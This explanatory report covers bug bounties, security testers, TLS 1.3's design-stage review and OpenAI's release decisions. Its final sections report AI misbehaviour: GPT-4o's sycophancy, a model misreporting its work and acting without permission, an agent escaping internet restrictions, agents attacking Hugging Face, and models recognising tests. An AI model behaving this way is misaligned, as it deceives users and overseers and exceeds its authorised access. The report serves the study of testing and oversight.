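A bounty would probably work less well for a less famous product. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that bounties work better the more prominent the software is. The company selling the invoice agent from the first section could match Google's rewards and still attract few people, because finding a flaw in Chrome also makes a researcher's reputation. Criminals also pay far more for flaws than either browser's bounty did, so a reward will mostly attract people who would not sell to criminals anyway.

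Finifter and colleagues also found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome, and attributed this to a difference in the browsers' architecture. Chrome already ran the code that processes web pages in a confined part of the system, which limited what an attacker could do with a mistake in that code. If that explains the difference, an early design decision by Chrome's engineers protected users in a way that Firefox's similar bounty budget could not.

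### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

The reward totals leave out the work of checking reports, which has since become the main problem for at least one bounty. Billions of devices use curl, a free program for transferring data. The project, led by its creator, Daniel Stenberg, started paying for reports in April 2019.

In May 2025, bogus reports written with AI flooded the programme (It's FOSS, *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun*, 2026). A language model can describe a nonexistent flaw in convincing technical detail, so a maintainer has to read the code to be sure. Stenberg added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Public ridicule of offenders helped somewhat. He also threatened to ban them, but a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.

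In January 2026, the curl project received seven bug bounty reports within sixteen hours and had received 20 so far that year, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. It stopped paying for reports at the end of that month, though it still accepts them. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

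If a maintainer needed two hours to check each of twenty reports and only one was real, finding that one flaw would take forty hours of checking. The reporter could produce the text in minutes and lost nothing if it was wrong. Ending the payments removed the incentive to submit doubtful reports in the hope of being paid. It also removed the reward for careful researchers, and it is hard to know how many of them will continue without it.

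AI has also helped people write good reports, more than a hundred of which Stenberg knew had led to corrections in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A later update to the page mentions that Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, so maintainers could search for bugs themselves. Curl shows what can happen to a small project that pays for reports but has few people to check them, whereas a company like Google can hire more.

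A company can receive more good reports of a flaw than it needs. In April 2026, Anand told an online shop that customers could complete a purchase for zero dollars. The shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report this in six weeks. If a bounty paid only the first reporter, the other ten would get nothing, and staff would still have to read all eleven reports. According to The Decoder, someone who handles such reports told Anand that once one person uses an AI tool to find a flaw, many nearly identical reports follow within days.

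### Hackers and testers

The ten reporters after the first told the shop nothing new. Outsiders are most useful to a company when they find what its own testers miss, and they may be able to do this because they use different methods or know different things.

For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people, a mix of testers, who check software before release, and benign hackers, who search finished software for flaws and report them, often for bounties. The researchers asked interviewees how they searched, how they had learned their skills and what got in their way. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), which includes the study, Votipka reports that both groups follow the same process but differ in the variety of security experience that guides it.

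Experience matters because someone has to suspect a flaw before testing for it. Suppose a tester and a hacker both examine the invoice agent's import function, which adds suppliers to the list of accounts the agent may pay. Both work out what the function does and try unusual input. The tester may concentrate on badly formed records, since those caused trouble in the previous version. The hacker has seen import functions in a dozen other products, and in several of them nobody had checked who was sending the data, so she sends a correct record from an unknown machine to see whether the function accepts it.

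Votipka also discusses how knowledge of the system, access to the development process and motivation affect a search. Testers probably have the advantage in access because they can ask the programmer why a function exists, while hackers have to infer it from outside.

Companies can teach their testers at least some of what hackers learn from experience, instead of relying only on hiring hackers. Votipka recommends security training for testers at work, as well as better support for hackers. A company could start by showing its testers what outsiders found, and how, in the reports it has already received. The study can't show how much this would help, because it relied on 25 people's descriptions of their own work and did not count the flaws each group found.

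Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 security reports for Chromium, covering 14 years, and 6,066 for Firefox, covering 10 years. Outsiders had submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports, including duplicates.

The two groups reported different mixtures of flaws. In Chromium, insiders most often reported buffer overruns and similar errors, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported buffer overruns and similar errors. Insiders there found flaws most often in the component that translates JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, into machine code, while outsiders found them most often in the code that handles the structure of a page.

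Some of this difference may come from tools, since the internal reports include flaws that the companies' automated tests found. Timing also matters, since 79% of the outsiders' reports in Chromium affected released versions, compared with half of the insiders'. Nearly 1,300 outsiders reported flaws in released versions and only 198 in development versions, although anyone can obtain those too. Atefi and colleagues suggest that companies should pay outsiders to look at development versions more often, because some flaws that reach users seem easy to catch before release.

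The researchers also compared the outsiders' reports with flaws that attackers had used. Attackers concentrated more on released versions and on serious flaws than the outsiders did. But the researchers could identify only 37 flaws used by attackers in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, too few for firm conclusions about what a bounty should reward.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

When two groups search the same software, a company can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

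Suppose the invoice company's testers find 40 flaws. Outside testers then examine the same version without seeing the first list and find 25, of which 10 are also on it. The outsiders have found 10 of the insiders' 40 flaws, or a quarter. If they found a quarter of all the flaws as well, their 25 must be a quarter of 100. In general, the estimate is the first group's total multiplied by the second group's total and divided by the number in common:

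40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Together the groups know of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 flaws, because 10 appear on both lists. About 45 would remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Some flaws show up as soon as anyone types a negative number into the payment field, while others appear only when three rare conditions coincide. Both groups will find many of the easy ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The same totals could, for example, come from software with 200 flaws:

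| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Found by insiders | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Found by both | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Estimate | 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 | 24 × 15 / 2 = 180 | 40 × 25 / 10 = 100 |

The method gives the right answer when it is applied to easy and hard flaws separately. When the company combines them, the eight easy flaws that both groups found make the groups look far more thorough than they were. There are 145 flaws left, 143 of them hard to find, but the company estimates only 45. It could do a separate calculation for each kind if it knew which flaws were easy, but it would have to judge that from the 55 it has already found.

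Data from Atefi and colleagues suggest that this is a realistic problem. When a second person reported the same flaw in Chromium or Firefox, they tended to do so soon after the first report. The researchers infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others can stay hidden for a long time.

The estimate can also be too high. If insiders mostly examine the payment component and outsiders mostly examine the settings page, they will find few flaws in common even if each group finds nearly everything in its own area. With 5 shared flaws instead of 10, the estimate doubles to 200. It would also be too high if the company repaired the flaws insiders found before the outsiders started, or if people in a bounty didn't bother to report suspected duplicates. Chance matters too when the overlap is this small. With 7 shared flaws the estimate is 143, and with 13 it is 77.

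For these reasons, the company should not announce that its agent has 45 flaws left. But if a second group finds 25 flaws and 15 of them are new, the small overlap shows that the first search was far from complete, and a third would probably find more.

### What one development group kept from a penetration test

Finding more flaws doesn't stop programmers from making the same mistakes in the next version. Poller and colleagues (2017), in *Can Security Become a Routine?*, asked whether an outside test can also change a team's ordinary routines. They followed one development group at a major software vendor for about a year, through a penetration test and its aftermath. Security consultants tested the group's product, reported the vulnerabilities they found and held a security workshop.

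The test made the developers more aware of security, but changing their practices permanently was harder because security had no proper place in how the group communicated and divided its work. For example, no one had the role of asking for security the way others ask for new features.

The group used agile development, in which a team plans its work in short cycles and picks tasks from a changing list. A penetration test fits in easily as long as each finding becomes a task. Suppose the consultants tell the invoice company that its import function accepts supplier records from any machine. A programmer adds an identity check and crosses the task off. For a lasting change, someone would have to ask who will be allowed to send data to a new function whenever the team plans one. Customers are unlikely to request this, so if raising the question is nobody's job, the team may remember it for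 a few weeks after the workshop and then forget it under pressure from the next deadline.

The researchers studied only one group and had no similar group without a penetration test for comparison. We therefore can't tell from the study how often such tests change a team's habits, or whether a longer workshop would have worked better. Still, the explanation fits Microsoft's use of security advisers, who could raise the question again at the next planning meeting.

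A company that buys a penetration test should decide in advance who will follow up on the findings and set aside time for that person to do it. It should also ask the testers which design decision allowed each flaw, because a list of separate repairs gives the team little reason to reconsider the design.

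## Outside researchers in the design stage: the TLS 1.3 encryption standard

Testers who examine finished software can identify the design decision that allowed a flaw, but by then other people have built on that decision. Starting in 2014, the engineers who maintain the web's main encryption standard, Transport Layer Security (TLS), invited outsiders to attack the next version while it was still a draft.

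TLS is a protocol, a set of rules for what two computers send each other and in what order. Browsers use it for every address that begins with https. If a customer logs in to her bank from a café, whoever runs the café's network can copy or alter the data passing through it. TLS should ensure that she has reached the real bank, that nobody else can read what she sends, and that neither side accepts a message changed on the way.

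A connection starts with a handshake. The browser and the server each send a random number and one half of a key exchange. From the two halves they both compute the same secret key, but an eavesdropper who saw both halves cannot. The server also sends a certificate, in which an organisation the browser trusts vouches for the server's public key, and a digital signature that only the server could have made. Each side then sends a "Finished" message containing a check value computed from the secret key and the handshake so far, which exposes any tampering, and after that they encrypt everything.

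No single company owns TLS. Netscape, an early browser maker, released its predecessor in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose open working groups write technical standards for the internet, took over development soon afterwards. Engineers at browser and network companies are the nearest equivalent to internal staff, since they draft the standard and then have to build it into their products.

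### Patching after release or attacking before it

Thyla van der Merwe's *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018) extends an account she published in 2016 with her supervisor, Kenneth Paterson, of how the working group changed its way of writing the standard. Up to version 1.2, released in 2008, the group designed a protocol, released it, and patched it after someone broke it. For version 1.3, the group asked researchers to break the drafts so that it could fix them before release.

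The BEAST attack of 2011 illustrates how slowly patches worked. TLS 1.0, from 1999, used the end of one encrypted message as the starting point for encrypting the next, a weakness cryptographers had known about since 1995. The working group removed it in version 1.1 in 2006, but many servers kept using 1.0. Five years later, two hackers showed how to exploit the weakness to recover the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Many site operators responded by switching to RC4, a cipher that BEAST did not affect but whose output researchers had long known to be slightly predictable. By 2013, researchers had found a way to exploit that predictability too. The IETF prohibited RC4 in February 2015, when 74.5% of roughly 150,000 surveyed sites still allowed it.

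Van der Merwe thinks the people who built and ran TLS too often waited for a working attack before they dropped a suspect mechanism. They had some reason to wait, since new software must still work with old software. Researchers gained most from a dramatic attack on a widely used protocol.

A patch could also miss the underlying problem. In 2009, researchers found that an attacker could start a connection to a server and then splice an honest user's connection onto it, so that the server treated all the traffic as the user's. The IETF patched this with an extension. In 2014, other researchers brought the attack back by combining several kinds of handshake whose interactions nobody had fully analysed. They called the new attack Triple Handshake.

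Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), fared worse. According to a timeline in lecture slides from SJTU, a university in Shanghai, WEP became a standard in 1997, and the first listed report of weaknesses came in March 2000. In January 2001, *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, described practical attacks that defeated WEP's security goals.

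One of WEP's faults was that it often reused the stream of secret bits it encrypted messages with. It combined each message with a stream by writing 0 where the two bits matched and 1 where they differed. Suppose WEP combines the messages 1011 and 0110 with the same stream, 1100. The encrypted versions are 0111 and 1010. An eavesdropper who combines these two in the same way gets 1101, the same result as combining the original messages. The secret stream cancels out, so if he can guess one message, he can work out the other.

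Borisov and colleagues traced the flaws to misuse of standard cryptographic building blocks. The rule against reusing a stream was old, so a cryptographer who read a draft before 1997 would probably have objected. By 2001, people had already bought equipment that used the faulty scheme.

These histories don't prove that early review made TLS 1.3 safer, though they make such review look attractive. Van der Merwe took part in the process she praises. Version 1.3 would have improved on 1.2 even without outside analysis of its drafts, because the first few drafts dropped many features that attackers had already exploited. Better evidence would be a new flaw that outsiders found in a draft and that the working group would otherwise have left in the final standard.

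### Researchers in the drafting

The working group issued its first draft in April 2014. According to Blanchet's *TLS 1.3 Verification* (2017), the IETF called on academics to analyse the drafts formally, with mathematical proofs. The academics needed no contract or confidentiality agreement to download each draft, comment on a public mailing list and publish whatever they found.

Some researchers helped design the protocol as well as check it. Draft 7 took much of its cryptographic core from OPTLS, which Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed to be simple and had analysed in detail. But OPTLS relied on a kind of certificate that few websites have, so the working group let a server use its ordinary signing key to sign a long-term key of the required kind.

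This workaround would have let a thief who used the signing key just once sign a key of his own and impersonate the website for a long time. The group then required a fresh signature for every connection, which made the protocol slower. Krawczyk and Wee's analysis was valuable, but people who knew how websites obtain certificates had to change the design, and somebody then had to analyse the new version.

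The working group also made the protocol easier to analyse. In version 1.2, the two computers encrypted the last handshake messages with the same keys they later used for data, which complicated the security proofs. Version 1.3 uses separate keys for the handshake and the data.

On 21 February 2016, researchers and standards engineers met in San Diego for a workshop called "TLSv1.3 Ready or Not?", or TRON. O'Donoghue (2016) writes that the organisers wanted security researchers to find flaws before the specification was published. Their prize for the work most likely to help the IETF included a trip to an IETF meeting in Berlin, where the winner could continue working with its engineers.

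After the workshop, the working group's chairs, Joe Salowey and Sean Turner, told the mailing list that researchers needed time for their analysis. They wanted to stop adding features and leaned strongly towards allowing six weeks for the last round of comments.

### One flaw, from a failed proof to a corrected draft

Four researchers from Oxford and Royal Holloway, University of London, analysed draft 10 with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols. As Cremers, Horvat and colleagues explain in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, they first translated the draft into rules for what an honest browser or server does with each message. Other rules described an attacker who controls the network, can read, block, alter and replay anything on it, and can steal some participants' long-term keys. The researchers assumed that the encryption itself could not be broken, so any attack they found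 would come from the way the messages fit together.

The researchers then wrote each security goal as a formula. Roughly, one goal is that if two parties have agreed on a session key and nobody has stolen their long-term keys beforehand, the attacker cannot know the session key. Tamarin starts from a violation of the formula and works backwards through the rules, searching for a sequence of steps that could have led to it. Any such sequence is an attack on the model. If Tamarin can rule out every such sequence, the goal holds for any number of simultaneous connections.

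Tamarin could not do this on its own because a browser can resume an old connection repeatedly, so the tool's backward search could loop forever. The researchers had to prove intermediate results to prevent this. The whole analysis took about six person-months and showed that Draft 10 met its main goals.

However, the working group planned to let a server request proof of identity from the user's computer in the middle of a connection, which draft 10 did not yet allow. A server might do this when an employee moves from ordinary pages on her company's website to the payroll. Her computer would reply with a certificate and a signature over a fingerprint of the handshake. When the researchers added this feature to their model, they could no longer prove that the server could correctly identify the computer it was connected to. They examined the step at which the proof failed and found an attack.

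Suppose Alice is the employee, Bob is the company's server, and Charlie runs another website that Alice visits. Alice connects to Charlie, who separately connects to Bob. Each pair stores a shared key so that they can resume the connection quickly, and Charlie gives the key he shares with Alice the same label that Bob gave the key he shares with Charlie. When Alice comes back, Charlie resumes his connection to Bob, passing Alice's random number to Bob and Bob's to Alice. He then asks Bob for the payroll. Bob demands proof of identity, Charlie passes the demand to Alice, and Alice signs.

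| Part of the resumed handshake | Between Alice and Charlie | Between Charlie and Bob | Did the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's random number | Alice's | Copied from Alice | Yes |
| Server's random number | Copied from Bob | Bob's | Yes |
| Label of the shared key | Copied from Bob | Bob's | Yes |
| Finished messages | Computed with the first shared key | Computed with the second shared key | No |

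Everything Alice signed is identical in both connections, so Charlie can forward her signature and Bob will accept it. Bob then mistakes Charlie for Alice and shows him the payroll. It is as if Alice had signed a note that read "This is Alice, in conversation 52" without naming the person she was talking to.

In *Revision 10*, Scott (2015) reported the attack to the public mailing list on 31 October 2015, before his team had finished its analysis. He supported a change already under discussion that would make the signature also cover the server's Finished message. Charlie would then have to make two messages from different keys match, which is probably impossible. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who had helped discover the Triple Handshake attack, replied that automated analysis was the best way to check such combinations of features, though he admitted he was biased.

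Draft 11 included both the new feature and the correction, so nobody had to persuade thousands of website operators to install a patch. In February 2016, Cremers and colleagues (2016) told the TRON workshop that they were about halfway through their proofs for the new draft.

The working group might have made the change anyway, since somebody had already proposed it. But according to van der Merwe, its members had not known that the new feature's safety depended on the change. Without the report, they could have dropped it for an unrelated reason.

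Another team analysed draft 10 at about the same time and found it secure, presumably because the new feature was not officially part of it. Cremers and his colleagues also looked at what the working group planned to do next. They were well placed to know, because Scott and van der Merwe spent part of the project as interns at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Their host there was Eric Rescorla, the editor of the standard. Scott (2017) credits the internship with leading to the collaboration. Conversations with insiders probably helped the researchers choose the right design to test.

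The working group did not act on everything the researchers reported. In draft 18, a browser that had proved its user's identity in the middle of a connection could not be sure that the server had registered the proof. Cremers and colleagues asked for the protocol to guarantee that both sides agreed on this, but draft 21 still did not. The researchers could argue their case on an open mailing list and publish it, but they had no power to delay the standard.

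### What browser and network companies found

Böck (2017), in *Why TLS 1.3 isn’t there yet*, reported that the working group had published draft 21 in July 2017 and was in its last round of comments, but that a significant number of connections were failing. The failures were caused by middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks use to monitor or filter traffic between their users and the internet. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many other companies, had switched on TLS 1.3 in 2016. It reported in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (2017) that more than a year later, no major browser had enabled it by default.

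A browser opens a connection by sending the newest version of TLS it supports. A server that supports only older versions should reply with the newest one it has, but many ended the connection instead. The designers therefore had the browser list version 1.2 as its newest and put the real version in an additional field that older software ignores.

This was not enough, according to Security Boulevard's *You Can Now Help Identify Middleboxes Holding Back TLS 1.3 Adoption* (2017). Many middleboxes also refused connections that lacked fields removed in version 1.3, although the older standard did not require them to. Nick Sullivan, Cloudflare's head of cryptography, thought the protocol's design was partly to blame, along with the manufacturers.

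Formal analysis could not have revealed this problem because the Tamarin model did not include badly programmed network devices that drop harmless messages. It contained honest computers that follow the rules and an attacker who breaks them to learn secrets or impersonate someone. Finding the problem required sending the new messages across real networks and counting the failures.

Browser makers could do this because they can switch on a feature for some of their users and compare the results. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, Chrome's developers describe controlling the release through field trials so that they could react to unexpected problems. They had also told the manufacturer Cisco that users behind certain firewalls would lose connections, and Cisco was preparing a fix. A university researcher would have struggled to collect such evidence.

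Later drafts put some of the missing fields back as dummies, which made a new connection resemble a resumed connection under version 1.2. By May 2018, the major browsers had switched on TLS 1.3 by default, according to Alessandro Ghedini of Cloudflare. Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019), in *The Era of TLS 1.3*, found that TLS 1.3 had more early support than any previous version, largely because a handful of global companies had pushed it into the market. The academics lacked that influence. If the companies had left the protocol switched off, few people would have used it, however good the proofs were.

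Some people with practical knowledge objected to a change that made the protocol more secure. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* quotes an objection from BITS, the technology policy division of an American financial industry group. Banks monitored traffic inside their networks using an older kind of key exchange, which lets anyone with the server's private key decrypt recorded connections. Version 1.3 removed this method because a thief with the key could decrypt them too. The working group had to choose between allowing the banks' monitoring and preventing such theft, and it kept the older method out.

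### What the proofs left out

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. The following spring, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack that the earlier analyses had missed. It applies to two machines that connect without certificates because their owners have given them the same secret key in advance. Each machine treats anyone else who has the key as the other machine.

Suppose a company's two data centres share such a key, and each can both send and answer requests. The first sends the second a request to check whether it has a backup copy of a file. An attacker on the network sends the request back to the first data centre, whose own server accepts the key and replies that it has the file. The reply appears to come from the second data centre, so the first might delete the only copy. The attacker does this without learning the key or reading any messages.

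Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas (2021), in *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, write that Drucker and Gueron discovered the Selfie attack by identifying a gap in the proofs. Kobeissi (2019), in *selfie attack*, was not particularly surprised by the omission, because earlier analyses had concentrated on attacks with much more damaging consequences. He had worked on one of those analyses himself, which gave him some reason to be lenient. A proof, like a threat model, covers only the situations its authors described. The IETF has since specified a way of preparing shared keys that addresses Selfie.

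The process was also slow, taking more than four years and 28 drafts. In early 2016, the chairs hoped to start the last round of comments in April, but the group was still in it in October 2017. Faulty middleboxes and changes to the design both contributed to the delay. Large changes could make an analysis obsolete within months, and van der Merwe and her colleagues had to build a substantially different model for draft 21. Academic journals were even slower. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) was submitted in October 2019 and appeared online in July 2021, though members of the team had published analyses of drafts since 2015.

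Outside testers of AI models usually get two weeks or less, which is too short for an analysis that takes six person-months. Not every company could expect researchers to volunteer for that long, either. Famous software attracts more researchers, as it does with bug bounties, and several teams published work on TLS 1.3 in leading venues before the standard was finished.

The researchers also depended on a public, precise specification. Van der Merwe and her colleagues could match their formal model of draft 21 to the text almost line by line. An AI company's unreleased model has no public draft, and outside reviewers see only what the company shows them. Even with full access, they would have no equivalent specification, because no written rules determine how a language model will respond to a new email.

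The software around the model is different because the company selling the invoice agent could write down exactly who may add an account to the approved list and which component may send money, then publish these rules before its programmers build anything. Researchers could look for a sequence of permitted steps that ends with a payment to a fraudster. Competitors would see the rules too, but the company could still keep its model and training data private.

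## Internal testers and the release decision: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Before an AI company releases a model, its employees may be the only people who can notice a fault. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers sensed a fault in an update to GPT-4o, and the company released the update anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what its internal tests had found.

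### An update that flattered its users

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

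By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The software developer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but compared this one to a good report on a service outage. The second explanation is still the company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't name the people who made the decision.

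The problem began in training, where OpenAI has a model write several answers to a prompt, scores them with a mixture of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

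An invented example shows how this can happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while signals based on pleasing the user give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. Two separate changes each move 30% of the weight from the main signal to the user-pleasing ones.

| | Main signal only | After one change (70% main, 30% pleasing) | After both changes (40% main, 60% pleasing) |
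|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Flattering answer | 5 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

With either change alone, training still favours the honest answer, but with both it starts to favour flattery. A company that tests its changes one at a time would therefore approve each of them, so it also has to test them together.

### Good scores and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also covered how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings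 and habits with those of users who had the old version.

OpenAI reserved external red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and it doesn't mention any outside researcher examining this update. The users in the A/B test were the only outsiders to try it, and nobody had asked them to look for faults.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. But such ratings can rise because a model praises bad plans. Suppose 1,000 users each rate one answer, and 100 of them have asked about a bad plan, such as spending their savings on lottery tickets. In the other 900 conversations, the two versions do equally well, and each gets 630 thumbs-up. Of the 100 people with bad plans, 40 like the old version's honest advice and 80 like the new version's praise. The old version gets 670 thumbs-up in total and the new one gets 710, and the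 whole difference comes from conversations that the new version handled worse.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work had not yet reached the people who approved updates. Testers could have run a simple test by showing the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing its responses.

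Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores and satisfied users and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The warning was probably less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If this had happened often, managers had some reason to discount the testers' unease. But the managers could have waited a few days while the testers collected the conversations that bothered them and looked for a pattern.

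Even a sycophancy test and a sharper warning might not have stopped the update, because nobody had a clear duty to act on them. OpenAI already measured how often its models invented facts or deceived people, but it used these results mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It could have treated a bad sycophancy score the same way. In the terms used earlier, the testers were informed and could advise, but OpenAI describes no one whose job was to stop an update because of the model's personality.

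OpenAI then promised to treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, if necessary on the basis of testers' judgement and even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These measures address the lack of a sycophancy test and the neglect of testers' warnings. They do less to assign responsibility, because OpenAI did not say which employee would block a bad launch.

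Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) discussed the case again in July, after the journalist Kashmir Hill described how a chatbot's answers had sent people "spiraling". It is hard to know how much harm of this kind the April update added in the few days it was in use.

### Why ethics staff lose arguments

Ali, Christin and colleagues had already described similar decisions in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), for which they interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launching software. Their concerns were hard to quantify, while the companies rewarded their colleagues for improving metrics. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on to learn about products and influence them. Workers who raised problems therefore took a considerable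 personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

Almost the same difficulty with numbers arose at OpenAI, where test scores and user ratings outweighed internal testers' feeling that something was off. The other obstacles are less evident in the company's account, which doesn't mention a deadline or anyone who was afraid to speak up. Ren and colleagues found similar resistance to red teaming in their interviews in China, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to ethics teams. But neither study tracked the outcomes of a set of disputed releases, so we can't tell from them how often internal staff win such arguments.

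If a tester can stop a bad release only because a particular vice-president trusts her, she loses that influence when a reorganisation moves the vice-president to another team. A written duty to stop the release would pass to her successor.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release because the model fell short of the company's standards for safety and alignment (doing what people intend), according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

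In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives a detailed account. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

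It had improved in other respects, writing better and being less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often on difficult tasks. Jain said OpenAI had to balance this persistence against staying within limits. For instance, an invoice agent might find that it lacks permission to open a supplier's file. A lazy agent would stop there and leave the invoice unpaid, while an overly persistent one might find a colleague's password in an old email and log in with it. Training that rewards only finished tasks encourages this excessive persistence.

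Most of the public account therefore comes from a named company official. Other outlets' versions of the Journal's report include a few details without naming a source. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing, and Reporter.gr says that the launch was only days or weeks away. These accounts don't report who made the final decision, what the model's scores were, or what score it needed.

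OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models, but it called GPT-6.1 Astra a separate case, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent ran on a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra.

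### What OpenAI released instead

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further for later versions. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its test results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them.

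The commentator Zvi quotes the main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancelled model may have been far worse, and OpenAI may have fixed most of the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or became more willing to accept it unless the company publishes comparable scores for the cancelled model.

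GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi expects tests to become more misleading, so he interprets similar scores as a decline. His interpretation is pessimistic, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass a release standard that it would fail in ordinary use.

OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported different results from their tests of GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model never did so, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time. Yet on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised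 attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk of the institute still found its behaviour worrying because it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two tests set different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. But the model OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra against had weaknesses that a perfect internal score did not reveal.

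### What had changed since April 2025

The safety staff had measurements in 2026, whereas the testers in 2025 had a feeling to weigh against the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, so OpenAI could compare the next version on both points. This time OpenAI had to weigh bad scores against better writing and less laziness. It had also promised after the GPT-4o episode to let deception block a launch, and had since introduced an alignment evaluation that new models had to pass before employees could use them.

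The possible harm also differed. GPT-4o's flattery could influence a user's decisions. An agent that exceeds its permission can do damage directly, and if it then misreports its actions, the user may not find out in time to limit the damage.

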